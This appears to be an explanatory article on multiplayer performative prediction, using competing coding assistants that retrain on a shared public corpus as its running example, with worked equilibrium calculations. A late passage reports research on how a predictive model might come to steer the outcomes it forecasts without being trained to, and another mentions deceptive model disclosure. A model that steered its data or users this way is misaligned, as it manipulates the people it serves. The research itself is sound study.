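# Competing AI assistants that retrain on a shared corpus: the theory of multiplayer performative prediction

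## How assistants come to learn from one another's output

A coding assistant uses a large language model to propose code while a developer works, and a writing assistant does the same for prose. The companies that deploy these assistants, called vendors here, train the underlying models on very large collections of text, much of it public, including code repositories, documentation, forum answers and web pages. Developers and writers publish some of what the assistants produce, so part of the public text that a vendor gathers for its next model was generated by an earlier model, either its own or a competitor's. Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies this kind of feedback loop, in which a deployed model changes the data that its makers later use to train and evaluate it. The multiplayer version of the theory covers several vendors that retrain on a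 shared corpus to which they have all contributed.

### One function and one help page

A developer who needs Python code to build a file path can use either of two standard modules, pathlib or os.path. If an assistant suggests code that uses pathlib as the developer types, the developer can accept, edit or ignore it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Ziegler and co-authors in which users of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, rejected about 70% of the suggestions they saw. Newer agents write whole files rather than single lines, but somebody usually still decides what to keep. People therefore filter and edit model output before it is published, so the published code can differ a good deal from the raw output.

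Suppose the developer keeps pathlib, renames a variable and pushes the file to a public repository. Usually nothing in the file records which lines a model wrote. Some months later, several vendors copy the repository into their training data, along with many others. (Training on public data is common. GitHub says it built its first Copilot models from publicly available data and hand-crafted code samples.) Training pushes each vendor's model towards the text in its training set, so each new model becomes slightly more likely to suggest pathlib to other developers, whose code goes into the next collection. One accepted suggestion has no measurable effect, but millions that favor the same choice might.

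Assistants can also learn from one another through published documents. A support engineer asks a chatbot how to fix a common fault, trims the answer and posts it on a public help page, where the next web crawl collects it. In the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the Chinese company DeepSeek states that it trained its V3 base model on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek adds that its base model may have picked up knowledge from other models indirectly.

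DeepSeek had a reason to prefer this account. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of deliberately training its R1 model on OpenAI outputs, which the company denied. But the admission doesn't depend on who was right, because any vendor that trains on a recent web crawl will take in the generated text already there. The same article makes this point about most other large language models.

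### Private logs and deliberate copying

Vendors also learn from assistant output in ways that bypass the public corpus, and these need keeping apart, because they connect the vendors differently.

One source of training data is the private log of what users do with an assistant's suggestions. On 24 April 2026, under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub began training on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of individual Copilot users who do not opt out; business and enterprise customers are exempt. The data includes suggestions users accepted or modified. GitHub may share it with affiliates such as its parent company, Microsoft, but says it will not pass it to third-party model providers.

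Cursor, a code editor with its own assistant, runs a much faster version of this process. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes an autocomplete model that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept or reject. In its simplified illustration, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The method needs feedback on the current model rather than the previous one, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects the data for the next step every 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson et al. write that most other vendors train on static datasets or paid labels and release a model every few months.

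A log of this kind ties a vendor's next model to its own last one. Competitors do not see it. (The separation isn't perfect. GitHub also collects the code around the user's cursor, and a rival's assistant may have written that code.)

The other route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Vendors routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. This is one company's allegation against its competitors, and the 16 million figure counts exchanges with Claude, not examples used in training. If the allegation is true, the companies chose to be influenced by Claude,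 since they picked the model, wrote the prompts, and could have stopped.

In the public loop, nobody chooses whether one assistant learns from another's output. A vendor that crawls repositories for good code cannot easily tell which of it came from a competitor's assistant, and the competitor cannot withdraw what its users have already published.

### Performative prediction with a single learner

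The theory starts with one vendor, whose published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence like "I promise", which does something in the world instead of describing it. A forecast can also do something in the world. If a navigation service predicts that a side road will be quick, drivers crowd onto it and it becomes slow. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this was too pessimistic, because at least one forecast comes true after publication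 if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) carried the idea over to machine learning. Let θ be the parameters of a model and z one item of data. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on that item, and the risk is the average loss over a distribution of data. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest risk on a fixed distribution. In the performative setting, the distribution depends on the model in use. The distribution map D(θ) is a function that gives the data distribution resulting from deploying the model θ. For a coding assistant, it covers everything that happens between the suggestion and the crawl: who uses the tool, what they accept, how they edit it and what they publish. A vendor would not normally know this function and would see only samples from the distribution it gives.

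Retraining then becomes a step that the vendor repeats. It deploys θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and fits the next model to that data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, since the data it generates never contradicts it. The vendor can test for stability by collecting fresh data, retraining, and checking whether the model changed.

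In the basic theory, the map has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever was deployed before it. This is a simplification, because real repositories keep old code for years, and some extensions of the theory drop this assumption.

### When retraining settles down

A single number is enough to show how the loop behaves. Call the use of pathlib convention A and the use of os.path convention B. Let h be the human rate, the share of cases in which people writing unaided choose A, and let x be the model rate, the share in which the vendor's model does. Assistants write a fraction s of the training text, and people write the rest. Assume that users keep A and B suggestions equally readily and that the model has no effect on the habits of people writing unaided. The corpus rate, the overall share of A in the training text, is then

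m = (1 − s)h + s·x

The model's loss is the squared error ℓ(z; x) = ½(z − x)², where z is 1 if an item in the corpus uses A and 0 if it uses B. The mean of the data minimises the average loss, so retraining sets the new x equal to m. With the invented values h = 0.6 and s = 0.3, a model that starts at x = 0.9 uses A far too often. The corpus rate is then 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69, which becomes the next model's rate. The two models after it have rates of 0.627 and about 0.608. Each round reduces the distance from the stable point, 0.6, to 30% of what it was.

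Whether retraining settles in general depends on how three quantities compare.

**Sensitivity (ε)** is how far the data distribution moves, at most, for a given change in the deployed model. Perdomo and colleagues measure movement between distributions with the earth mover's distance W₁: picture each distribution as a pile of sand, and take the least total work (amount times distance) that turns one pile into the other. A map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

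W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two parameter vectors. In the example all the data sits at 0 or 1. Changing the model rate from x to x′ changes the corpus rate by s·|x − x′|, and that much sand has to travel a distance of 1. So ε = s: the sensitivity of the corpus is simply the assistant share, here 0.3.

**Smoothness (β)** is the most that the training signal, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, can change per unit of change in the data z. The full definition sets the same limit on how fast the slope changes with the parameters. For the squared loss above, the slope is x − z, so moving z by some amount changes the slope by the same amount, and β = 1.

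**Strong convexity (γ)** is a floor under the curvature of the loss. A loss with high γ is a steep-sided bowl whose lowest point is hard to shift, while a loss with γ near zero is almost flat, and a slight tilt sends its lowest point a long way. The squared loss has second derivative 1 everywhere, so γ = 1. (Leaving out the factor ½ would double both β and γ and leave their ratio alone.)

The convergence result follows from chaining the three together. Suppose two deployed models lie a distance d apart. The data distributions they produce differ by at most εd. At the parameters that were best for one distribution, the slope of the average loss under the other is then at most βεd, where it would have been zero. Because the bowl curves at a rate of at least γ, the new lowest point is no more than βεd/γ away. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by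 at most

ρ = εβ/γ

which is the contraction factor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1 there is exactly one stable model, and that repeated retraining reaches it from any starting point, with at most a fraction ρᵏ of the initial distance left after k rounds. In the example ρ = s = 0.3, and after three rounds 2.7% of the error remains.

If assistants wrote 90% of the corpus, ρ would be 0.9, and the error would need about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth. At one release every few months, that would take most of a decade, but the model would still converge to the human rate because the remaining 10% of the corpus is human text. At s = 1 there is no human text to correct the model, so every value of x is stable and the model stays wherever it started.

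The condition is sufficient for convergence, and it is tight in the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the assumptions is dropped, there are problems on which retraining never converges. In one example, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data is y = εθ. Because this loss has no curvature, the best reply to even a slightly positive y is θ = −1, and the best reply to the negative y that follows is θ = 1. The models therefore alternate between the two endpoints forever, however small ε is. A loop with ρ above 1 may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

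It is less clear how much of this carries over to real assistants. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses in their parameters, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, call the regime the theorem covers limited even for simpler models. In the example, x stands for one habit of a model, not its billions of weights, so the example is reasonable for thinking about the direction and rough size of the feedback but poorly suited to predicting how any particular product will behave.

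A stable model is also not necessarily the best one the vendor could deploy. With h = 0.6 and s = 0.3, a vendor that accounted for its own effect on the corpus would choose x = 0.675. That raises the corpus rate to about 0.62, and a corpus that leans further towards one convention is slightly easier to predict. The average loss falls from 0.120 to about 0.119 even though the model no longer matches its data. Plain retraining lowers the loss only through what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, which fits the model to the data as it stands. A vendor that accounts for its effect on the corpus can also use what they call steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier.

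All of this assumes that one vendor's model and a fixed human population determine the corpus. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of several mapping services that forecast travel times on the same roads. Drivers respond to all the forecasts, and every service then observes the same traffic. Vendors of competing coding assistants are in the same position. With two vendors, the distribution map takes both models as input, and each vendor controls only its own. A vendor can retrain, see no change and conclude that its model is stable, then find a few months later that a competitor's new release has changed the corpus. Is there a pair of models in which each is the best fit to the data the two produce together, and would vendors that retrain separately ever reach it?

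## The game between vendors and its two kinds of equilibrium

Narang and colleagues model the vendors as players in a decision-dependent game. A game consists of a set of players, the choices available to each, and a loss for each player that can depend on everyone's choices. In a decision-dependent game, the choices also change the data that determine the losses.

### Players, losses and data

There are n vendors. Vendor i chooses the parameters xᵢ of its model, and x without a subscript stands for the full list of deployed models, (x₁, …, xₙ). Each vendor tries to minimise its own average loss:

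Lᵢ(x) = the average of ℓᵢ(xᵢ; z) over z drawn from Dᵢ(x)

The multiplayer theory differs from the single-vendor theory in that the distribution map Dᵢ takes every vendor's model as input. A rival's new release can therefore raise or lower vendor i's loss even if vendor i's own model stays the same.

Narang and colleagues also let a rival's model enter the loss function ℓᵢ directly, but they note that most practical cases don't need this. They call a game without that direct link separable. Training on a corpus gives a separable game, because how well a model predicts a line of Python depends only on the model and the line. A vendor's optimisation problem therefore contains only its own parameters, so it can ignore its competitors' models when it retrains, even though all the vendors helped produce the data.

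In some of their examples the players see the same data, and in others they do not. Each university receives its own applications, which students write with several universities in mind, so each university needs its own Dᵢ. A single map D is enough for the mapping services and for vendors that crawl the same public repositories. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) assume one common distribution throughout and record how vendors influence one another in what they call the reflexivity matrix. The entry in row i and column j bounds how far vendor i's best-fitting model moves when vendor j's model moves by one unit.

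The comparison between vendors and mapping services is inexact. Vendors filter and weight their crawls differently, and GitHub also trains on a log of Copilot suggestions that its rivals never see. A vendor with such a log has its own Dᵢ, which its last model influences more than it influences any other vendor's. The definitions below hold whether or not vendors share a single corpus, but the numerical example assumes they do.

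### Two tests for a candidate model

Suppose all the vendors have deployed their models, and one of them is considering a replacement. It could score the candidate on the corpus it has just collected. If no vendor can find a candidate that beats its current model on this test, the models form a **performatively stable equilibrium**. In symbols, x* is performatively stable if, for every vendor i,

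xᵢ* minimises the average of ℓᵢ(xᵢ; z) over z drawn from Dᵢ(x*)

The vendor searches over xᵢ while the data stay fixed at those x* produced. Retraining is this same search, so at a stable equilibrium every vendor can retrain and get its old model back.

The vendor could instead ask how the candidate would score on the corpus that would exist if it had deployed the candidate, with its rivals' models unchanged. If no vendor can improve on this test, the models form a **Nash equilibrium**:

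xᵢ* minimises the average of ℓᵢ(xᵢ; z) over z drawn from Dᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*)

where x₋ᵢ* is the list of all the other vendors' models. Here xᵢ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the map, and the data move with the candidate.

A vendor can score a candidate model on the present corpus using data it already has, but scoring the model on the corpus it would bring about requires data that nobody has collected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same point about a single learner, which cannot in general tell from its existing data how a model other than its current one would perform once deployed.

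Narang and colleagues show where the equilibria part by splitting the slope of vendor i's loss with respect to its own model into two terms:

slope of Lᵢ with respect to xᵢ = Pᵢ + Qᵢ

Pᵢ is the average slope of the loss function with the data held fixed. It measures how much better the model could fit the current corpus. Qᵢ is the slope that comes from the data shifting when vendor i changes its model, with the model used for scoring held fixed. It measures how much easier or harder the corpus becomes to predict.

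Retraining uses Pᵢ but not Qᵢ. With convex losses and no limits on the parameters, a set of models is performatively stable exactly when Pᵢ = 0 for every vendor, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires Pᵢ + Qᵢ = 0. So if Qᵢ is not zero at a stable equilibrium, vendor i could lower its loss by moving its model slightly away from the best fit, though it could not tell this from its training data. Qᵢ covers only the vendor's own effect on the data, and neither term includes its rivals' effects, since each vendor takes the other models as given.

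### Two vendors and one convention

The example of pathlib (convention A) and os.path (convention B) extends to several vendors with one new quantity, the usage share wᵢ, which is the fraction of assistant-written text that comes from vendor i. The usage shares add up to 1. With xᵢ for the rate at which vendor i's model uses A, and the human rate h and assistant share s as before, the corpus rate is

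m = (1 − s)h + s(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

Every vendor has the squared loss of the single-vendor example, ½(z − xᵢ)². Averaged over the corpus, this comes to

Lᵢ = ½(xᵢ − m)² + ½m(1 − m)

The term ½(xᵢ − m)² is the misfit between the model and the corpus, which the vendor can remove by setting xᵢ = m. The term ½m(1 − m) is the loss that remains even when the model fits perfectly, because the corpus is a mixture of As and Bs. It is largest when the mixture is even and zero when the whole corpus uses one convention.

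Holding m fixed and differentiating gives Pᵢ = xᵢ − m. For the other term, a small rise in xᵢ raises m by s·wᵢ times as much, and each unit of m changes the loss of a fixed model by ½ − xᵢ, so

Qᵢ = s·wᵢ(½ − xᵢ)

At the stable equilibrium, Pᵢ = 0, so every vendor has xᵢ = m. Substituting this into the formula for the corpus rate gives m = (1 − s)h + s·m, and for s below 1 the only solution is m = h. With h = 0.6, every model and the corpus settle at 0.6, regardless of the number of vendors or their market shares.

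Qᵢ is negative at that point. With s = 0.5 and two equal vendors, s·wᵢ = 0.25 and Qᵢ = 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.025. Either vendor would therefore lower its loss by using A slightly more often than the corpus does. It would fit the data slightly less well, but the data would become more uniform.

Setting Pᵢ + Qᵢ to zero and rearranging gives the condition for a Nash equilibrium:

xᵢ − ½ = (m − ½) / (1 − s·wᵢ)

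Each vendor exaggerates the corpus's lean away from an even split, by a factor that grows with the vendor's own influence s·wᵢ. For two equal vendors, with u = x − ½, the corpus formula gives m − ½ = 0.05 + 0.5u and the Nash condition gives 0.75u = m − ½. Together these give u = 0.2, so both models use A at a rate of 0.70 and the corpus rate is 0.65. A vendor that went beyond 0.70 would lose more from misfit than it gained from uniformity.

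With a single vendor, this reduces to the steering calculation in the previous section and has the same structure as a biased-coin example that Perdomo and colleagues used to distinguish stable models from optimal ones. With ten equal vendors, each has an influence of 0.05, and the same steps give u = 0.05/0.45, or about 0.111.

| Case (h = 0.6, s = 0.5) | Influence of each decision-maker | Model rate x | Corpus rate m | Average loss |
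|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium, any number of vendors | ignored | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.1200 |
| Nash equilibrium, ten equal vendors | 0.05 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.1194 |
| Nash equilibrium, two equal vendors | 0.25 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.1150 |
| Two vendors acting as one | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.1000 |

As more vendors share the influence, the incentive to steer weakens and the Nash equilibrium moves closer to the stable one. But the number of vendors matters less than how evenly they share the market. If one of two vendors has 80% of usage and the other 20%, their Nash rates are 0.875 and 0.75, and the corpus rate is 0.725, compared with 0.65 for two equal vendors. Every row of Mahrous and Di Pietro's reflexivity matrix for this market is (0.4, 0.1), so the large vendor moves the small one's best fit four times as far as the small vendor moves the large one's.

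The calculation holds only when each s·wᵢ is below ½, because the curvature of Lᵢ with respect to xᵢ is 1 − 2s·wᵢ. If s·wᵢ is above ½, meaning one vendor writes more than half of all the training text, that vendor's loss curves downward. The first-order condition then gives the vendor's worst choice instead of its best, and the vendor does best at an endpoint, writing only A or only B. In the last row of the table, s·wᵢ is exactly ½, so the loss is a straight line that falls all the way to x = 1.

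A high total assistant share also moves the Nash equilibrium far from the stable one, even when no single vendor is dominant. For two equal vendors, the Nash rate is 0.9 at s = 0.6 and reaches 1 at about s = 0.62, while the stable equilibrium stays at 0.6. Above roughly s = 0.71, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which both assistants always write B, though people prefer A. Neither vendor can do better by switching alone, because the other has filled the corpus with B. Narang and colleagues warn that Nash equilibria are hard to find in general because these games often fail to be monotone. Strong monotonicity would guarantee a single Nash equilibrium, but their sufficient conditions for it are restrictive. They include a contraction factor below ½, whereas a factor below 1 is enough for a unique stable equilibrium.

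They also prove a bound on the distance between the equilibria. In this example, the bound is the same for two equal vendors as for ten, because it depends on how sensitive the data are to all the models together. The actual gap in each model's rate depends on each vendor's own influence, so it shrinks from 0.1 with two vendors to about 0.01 with ten.

### Steering as a shared benefit

As the last column of the table shows, every vendor's loss is lower at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable one. The loss measures only how predictable the corpus is, so a lower loss doesn't mean that people are better off. People's own preference for A stays at 60% throughout, and the loss falls because the public record of what they and their assistants write becomes less varied. Narang and colleagues leave open how either equilibrium compares with what would be best for everyone.

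The vendors have a free-rider problem. Suppose both models are at the stable equilibrium of 0.6 and one vendor alone makes its best move, to x = 0.65. The corpus rate rises to 0.6125. The moving vendor's loss falls from 0.1200 to about 0.1194, but its rival's loss falls further, to about 0.1188, because both get the same more uniform corpus and the rival's model has less misfit. In the market split 80 to 20, the large vendor ends with a loss of about 0.111 and the small one with 0.100.

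Merging the vendors changes so much because a vendor that steers alone bears all the loss from the misfit but receives only part of the benefit, so it stops early. Two vendors that coordinate count the benefit to both, and in this example they go all the way to x = 1, where 80% of the corpus uses A.

### Performative power

The quantity s·wᵢ is close to one that three computer scientists have proposed for use in competition policy. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted a measure of a digital platform's power that would not require anyone to define the market it operates in, which is notoriously hard for platforms. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its algorithm:

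P = the maximum, over the firm's possible actions f, of the average over participants u of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

Here z(u) is participant u's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a distance measure chosen to suit the harm in question. If the data are random, the definition uses the expected distance. The definition is causal, so an investigator can estimate P by experiment without knowing the firm's goals.

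To measure a vendor's performative power, we treat the items in the corpus as the participants and count a switch between A and B as a distance of 1. Starting from the stable equilibrium, one of two equal vendors can disrupt the corpus most by never suggesting A. The corpus rate would then fall from 0.60 to 0.45, so the vendor's performative power is 0.15. The two vendors acting together have a power of 0.30, and one of ten equal vendors has 0.03.

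Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with low performative power has little to gain from steering. A single firm that fits past data instead of steering optimally incurs an extra loss of at most four times the product of P and the rate at which the loss changes with the data. For several firms at a Nash equilibrium, they bound how far each firm's model falls short of the best fit to the data the firms jointly produce, and this bound is also proportional to that firm's own power. In the running example, the shortfall is the misfit term, which is 0.00125 with two vendors and about 0.000015 with ten.

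Hardt and colleagues' closest result to the shared-corpus case is for a mixture economy, in which all firms have the same loss function and each participant picks one of C firms at random. As C grows, a symmetric Nash equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point of the monopolist's problem. If the C firms collude, their powers add up and they choose what a monopolist would. Hardt and colleagues mention that common ownership, where the same large investors hold shares in many competitors, might lead firms to behave this way without an explicit agreement.

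In another of their models, two firms decide whom to accept, and participants always go to the firm that offers them more. At a symmetric Nash equilibrium, neither firm has any performative power. Two firms are enough for this result, as in the classical economic model in which two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither makes a profit. The running example, by contrast, keeps usage shares fixed, so a vendor that distorts its suggestions loses no customers. If developers readily left an assistant whose suggestions suited them less well, the misfit term would understate the vendor's loss from steering, and the Nash rate of 0.70 would be too high.

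### Rivals that a vendor cannot inspect

Narang and colleagues assume that each player observes the other players' actions. An earlier version of their paper makes the stronger assumption that each player has full information about the others' parameters. They argue that if the population can respond to a deployed model, competitors can do so too. On its face, this seems wrong for commercial assistants, since vendors often keep their parameters secret and developers respond to suggestions without seeing the parameters behind them.

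The objection does no damage to the stable equilibrium. In a separable game the vendor needs only a sample of the corpus in order to retrain, and that sample already includes whatever its rivals have done. It matters less than one might expect for the Nash equilibrium either. In the running example the Nash condition contains the corpus rate m, which a vendor can measure, and its own influence s·wᵢ. No rival's model appears in it. (A vendor that did want to know a rival's rate could buy a subscription and count how often the assistant suggests pathlib.)

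A vendor would find it hard to learn its own influence. Public files rarely record which assistant wrote them, so the vendor cannot simply count its share of the corpus. Vendors that underestimate their influence behave more like plain retrainers. If two vendors each had an influence of 0.25 but believed it was 0.1, they would settle at a rate of 0.625 instead of 0.70. If they believed it was zero, they would settle at the stable equilibrium.

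Vendors could try to find the Nash equilibrium by experiment. In one method that Narang and colleagues analyse, each player randomly perturbs its model, deploys it, and observes only its own loss. The number of rounds grows as d²/ε², where d is the number of parameters and ε is the squared distance from the equilibrium that the player will tolerate. Even for a single parameter and ε = 0.01, this means on the order of 10,000 deployments before any constant factors, and a vendor that releases a model every few months will never make that many. If players know how their own models affect the data, and the effect is linear, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε instead. So a vendor could plausibly approach the Nash equilibrium only if it already had a good estimate of its influence on the data.

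Vendors can also mislead one another about the models they deploy. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) distinguishes the model an institution deploys from the one it discloses, and treats disclosure as a strategic choice. False disclosure could mislead a competitor that tries to forecast how the corpus will change. It would not mislead a competitor that only retrains, because only the deployed model's output reaches the corpus.

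### Losses other than squared error

The incentive to steer is not specific to squared error, which vendors do not use to train language models. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasters whose predictions affect the outcome. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster whose forecast has no effect on events gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper, and the logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train current language models.

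They prove that for any such rule, the best-scoring forecast differs from the accurate one in some situations, even where the forecast only weakly affects the outcome and only one forecast is accurate. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it lies at the edge of the range. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in a model with two outcomes. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that this happens because, as in the running example, all of these rules give a higher expected score when the outcome is more predictable.

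Replacing squared error with logarithmic loss changes the Nash equilibrium only modestly. For two equal vendors, the Nash condition becomes x − m = 0.25·x(1 − x)·log(x/(1 − x)), which gives a model rate of about 0.68 and a corpus rate of about 0.64, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 under squared error. The change is larger under collusion, where the vendors would stop at about 0.82 instead of going to 1, because the logarithmic loss for a confident error has no upper limit.

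How far a loss function can reduce this incentive depends on the number of possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for predictions with two outcomes, one can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to an accurate one, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. This is impossible for three or more outcomes. A coding assistant chooses among many thousands of possible next fragments of text, so the impossibility result is the relevant one in practice.

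The other simplifications in the loss matter more. Neural network losses are not convex, so Pᵢ = 0 may mark a point where training gets stuck rather than the best fit, and there may be many such points. The split into Pᵢ and Qᵢ still holds, because it only requires that the slopes exist, but a single stable equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

The example uses xᵢ both as the probability that the training loss scores and as the rate at which the assistant writes A. These two quantities differ if the assistant always proposes its most probable option, because a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 then writes A every time. If both vendors' assistants do this at s = 0.5, the corpus rate rises to 0.8, and each model's probability for A rises to 0.8 at the next retraining. This shift is much larger than the one the Nash equilibrium produces, and it happens without either vendor trying to steer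 the corpus.

### Aims other than accuracy

A company ultimately wants subscribers and revenue, and perhaps wants developers to use its own cloud services and libraries, rather than low prediction error for its own sake. The framework can accommodate these goals. Narang and colleagues give an example with two ride-sharing firms, in which each firm's loss is its negative revenue plus a penalty on high prices, and demand depends on both firms' prices. Hardt and colleagues remark that the distinction between learning and steering applies to objectives of any kind.

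Suppose that both vendors profit when more public code uses convention A, and subtract v·m from each one's loss, where v is the value they attach to the corpus rate. Pᵢ does not change, because a vendor that fits a fixed corpus cannot alter m. Qᵢ becomes s·wᵢ(½ − xᵢ − v). The stable equilibrium therefore remains at 0.6, while the Nash rate for two equal vendors becomes 0.7 + v. With v = 0.1 the models write A 80% of the time. With v = −0.3, so that the vendors favor B, they write A only 40% of the time and the corpus ends up evenly split. Commercial interests can thus push the Nash equilibrium in either direction, whereas prediction error alone pushes it towards whichever convention is already ahead. (A vendor might also build a preference into training itself, as a constant push away from the corpus rate. This tilt does move the stable equilibrium, and it has a section of its own below.)

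Vendors may also care more about beating their competitors' accuracy than about accuracy itself. Hudson studies forecasters who advise a decision-maker and whose scores are zero-sum: each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. He proves that this removes their incentive to influence which action the decision-maker takes, because a more predictable outcome raises everybody's score equally and the gains cancel. The same happens in the running example if vendor 1 minimises L₁ − L₂. The term ½m(1 − m) drops out, and with two equal vendors the Nash equilibrium is at 0.6, the same as the stable equilibrium. How much vendors would steer therefore depends on whether their customers judge an assistant by its own accuracy or by how it compares with its competitors.

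None of this requires a vendor to plan its effect on the corpus. Hudson lists ways a system might come to steer without being trained to. A model might search over possible predictions for the ones that will score best, or generalize from historical data to a setting where it can affect the result. Developers might build a powerful model by some process other than gradient-based updating. Selection could also favor steering, either when developers keep the best-scoring of several models or through economic competition.

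Selection seems weak when vendors share a corpus. In the free-rider calculation above, the vendor that steered cut its own loss by only about 0.5 per cent, and it would have to detect that effect in a corpus that changes for many other reasons. Its rival, which only retrained, gained twice as much, so a market that rewarded the more accurate assistant would have rewarded the rival.

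## When repeated retraining converges

If vendors that only retrain converge, they converge to a performatively stable equilibrium, but they might never converge. Narang and colleagues prove that they do converge if the data respond weakly enough to the models. Their theorem extends Perdomo and colleagues' result for a single vendor.

### The theorem and its constants

The theorem assumes that all vendors retrain at the same time in each round and fit their models exactly. It uses the same three kinds of constant as the single-vendor theorem, but γ now stands for sensitivity and α for curvature.

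Each vendor i has its own smoothness βᵢ, which limits how fast the slope of its loss changes with the data, and its own sensitivity γᵢ, which now refers to a change in the whole list of models. The size of that change combines every vendor's parameters in the usual way, as the square root of a sum of squares. The curvature α is a floor for all vendors at once: on any fixed corpus, each vendor's average loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least α. (If rivals' models entered the losses directly, this would not be enough, and the fixed-data game as a whole would have to be strongly monotone.)

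The contraction factor is

ρ = √[(β₁γ₁/α)² + … + (βₙγₙ/α)²]

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable equilibrium x*, and

‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖ ≤ ρ · ‖xₜ − x*‖

Each round therefore removes at least a fixed proportion of the remaining distance, which is called linear convergence. With one vendor, ρ is the same factor as before. If ρ is 1 or more, a stable equilibrium may not exist.

Training on a corpus is a separable game, and Narang and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version of their general theorem for such games, which lets each vendor have its own curvature αᵢ. Suppose two vendors each have βᵢγᵢ = 0.4, with curvatures of 1 and 0.5. The general theorem uses the lower curvature for both and gives ρ ≈ 1.13, so it doesn't guarantee convergence. The separable version gives ρ ≈ 0.89, so the vendors converge.

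### Why the models draw together

The proof extends the single-vendor argument to whole lists of models. Two different lists, x and x′, start a distance d apart, and each goes through one round of retraining.

The two corpora that vendor i would collect are at most γᵢd apart in earth mover's distance, by the definition of sensitivity. If a quantity changes by at most one unit per unit of change in the data, its averages over the two corpora differ by at most this distance. The slope of the loss changes by at most βᵢ per unit of change in the data, so for any one candidate model, the average slopes on the two corpora differ by at most βᵢγᵢd. Putting all the vendors' slopes into one list and applying Pythagoras gives a total difference of at most √[(β₁γ₁)² + … + (βₙγₙ)²] · d, which is where the sum of squares in ρ comes from.

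The last step is the same as with one vendor. When the slopes differ by that amount and the losses have curvature of at least α, the two lists of best fits are at most ρd apart.

One round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two lists by at most ρ. The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink distances. The models' moves from round to round shrink at least as fast as the powers of ρ, so the total distance moved is finite and the models approach a limit. There cannot be two stable equilibria, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

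### Market structure and the running example

In the example of pathlib and os.path, βᵢ = 1 and α = 1, as they were with a single vendor. If each model rate xⱼ changes by Δⱼ, the corpus rate changes by s(w₁Δ₁ + … + wₙΔₙ). For a change of a given total length, this is largest when each vendor's change is proportional to its usage share, which gives γᵢ = s√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) for every vendor. Hence

ρ = s · √[n(w₁² + … + wₙ²)]

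The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. When usage shares are equal, the index is 1/n and ρ = s for any number of vendors. If all the models start 0.2 away from the human rate and s = 0.5, the gap falls to 0.1 after one round, 0.05 after two, and below 0.001 after eight. At s = 0.9, the gap is still about 0.07 after ten rounds.

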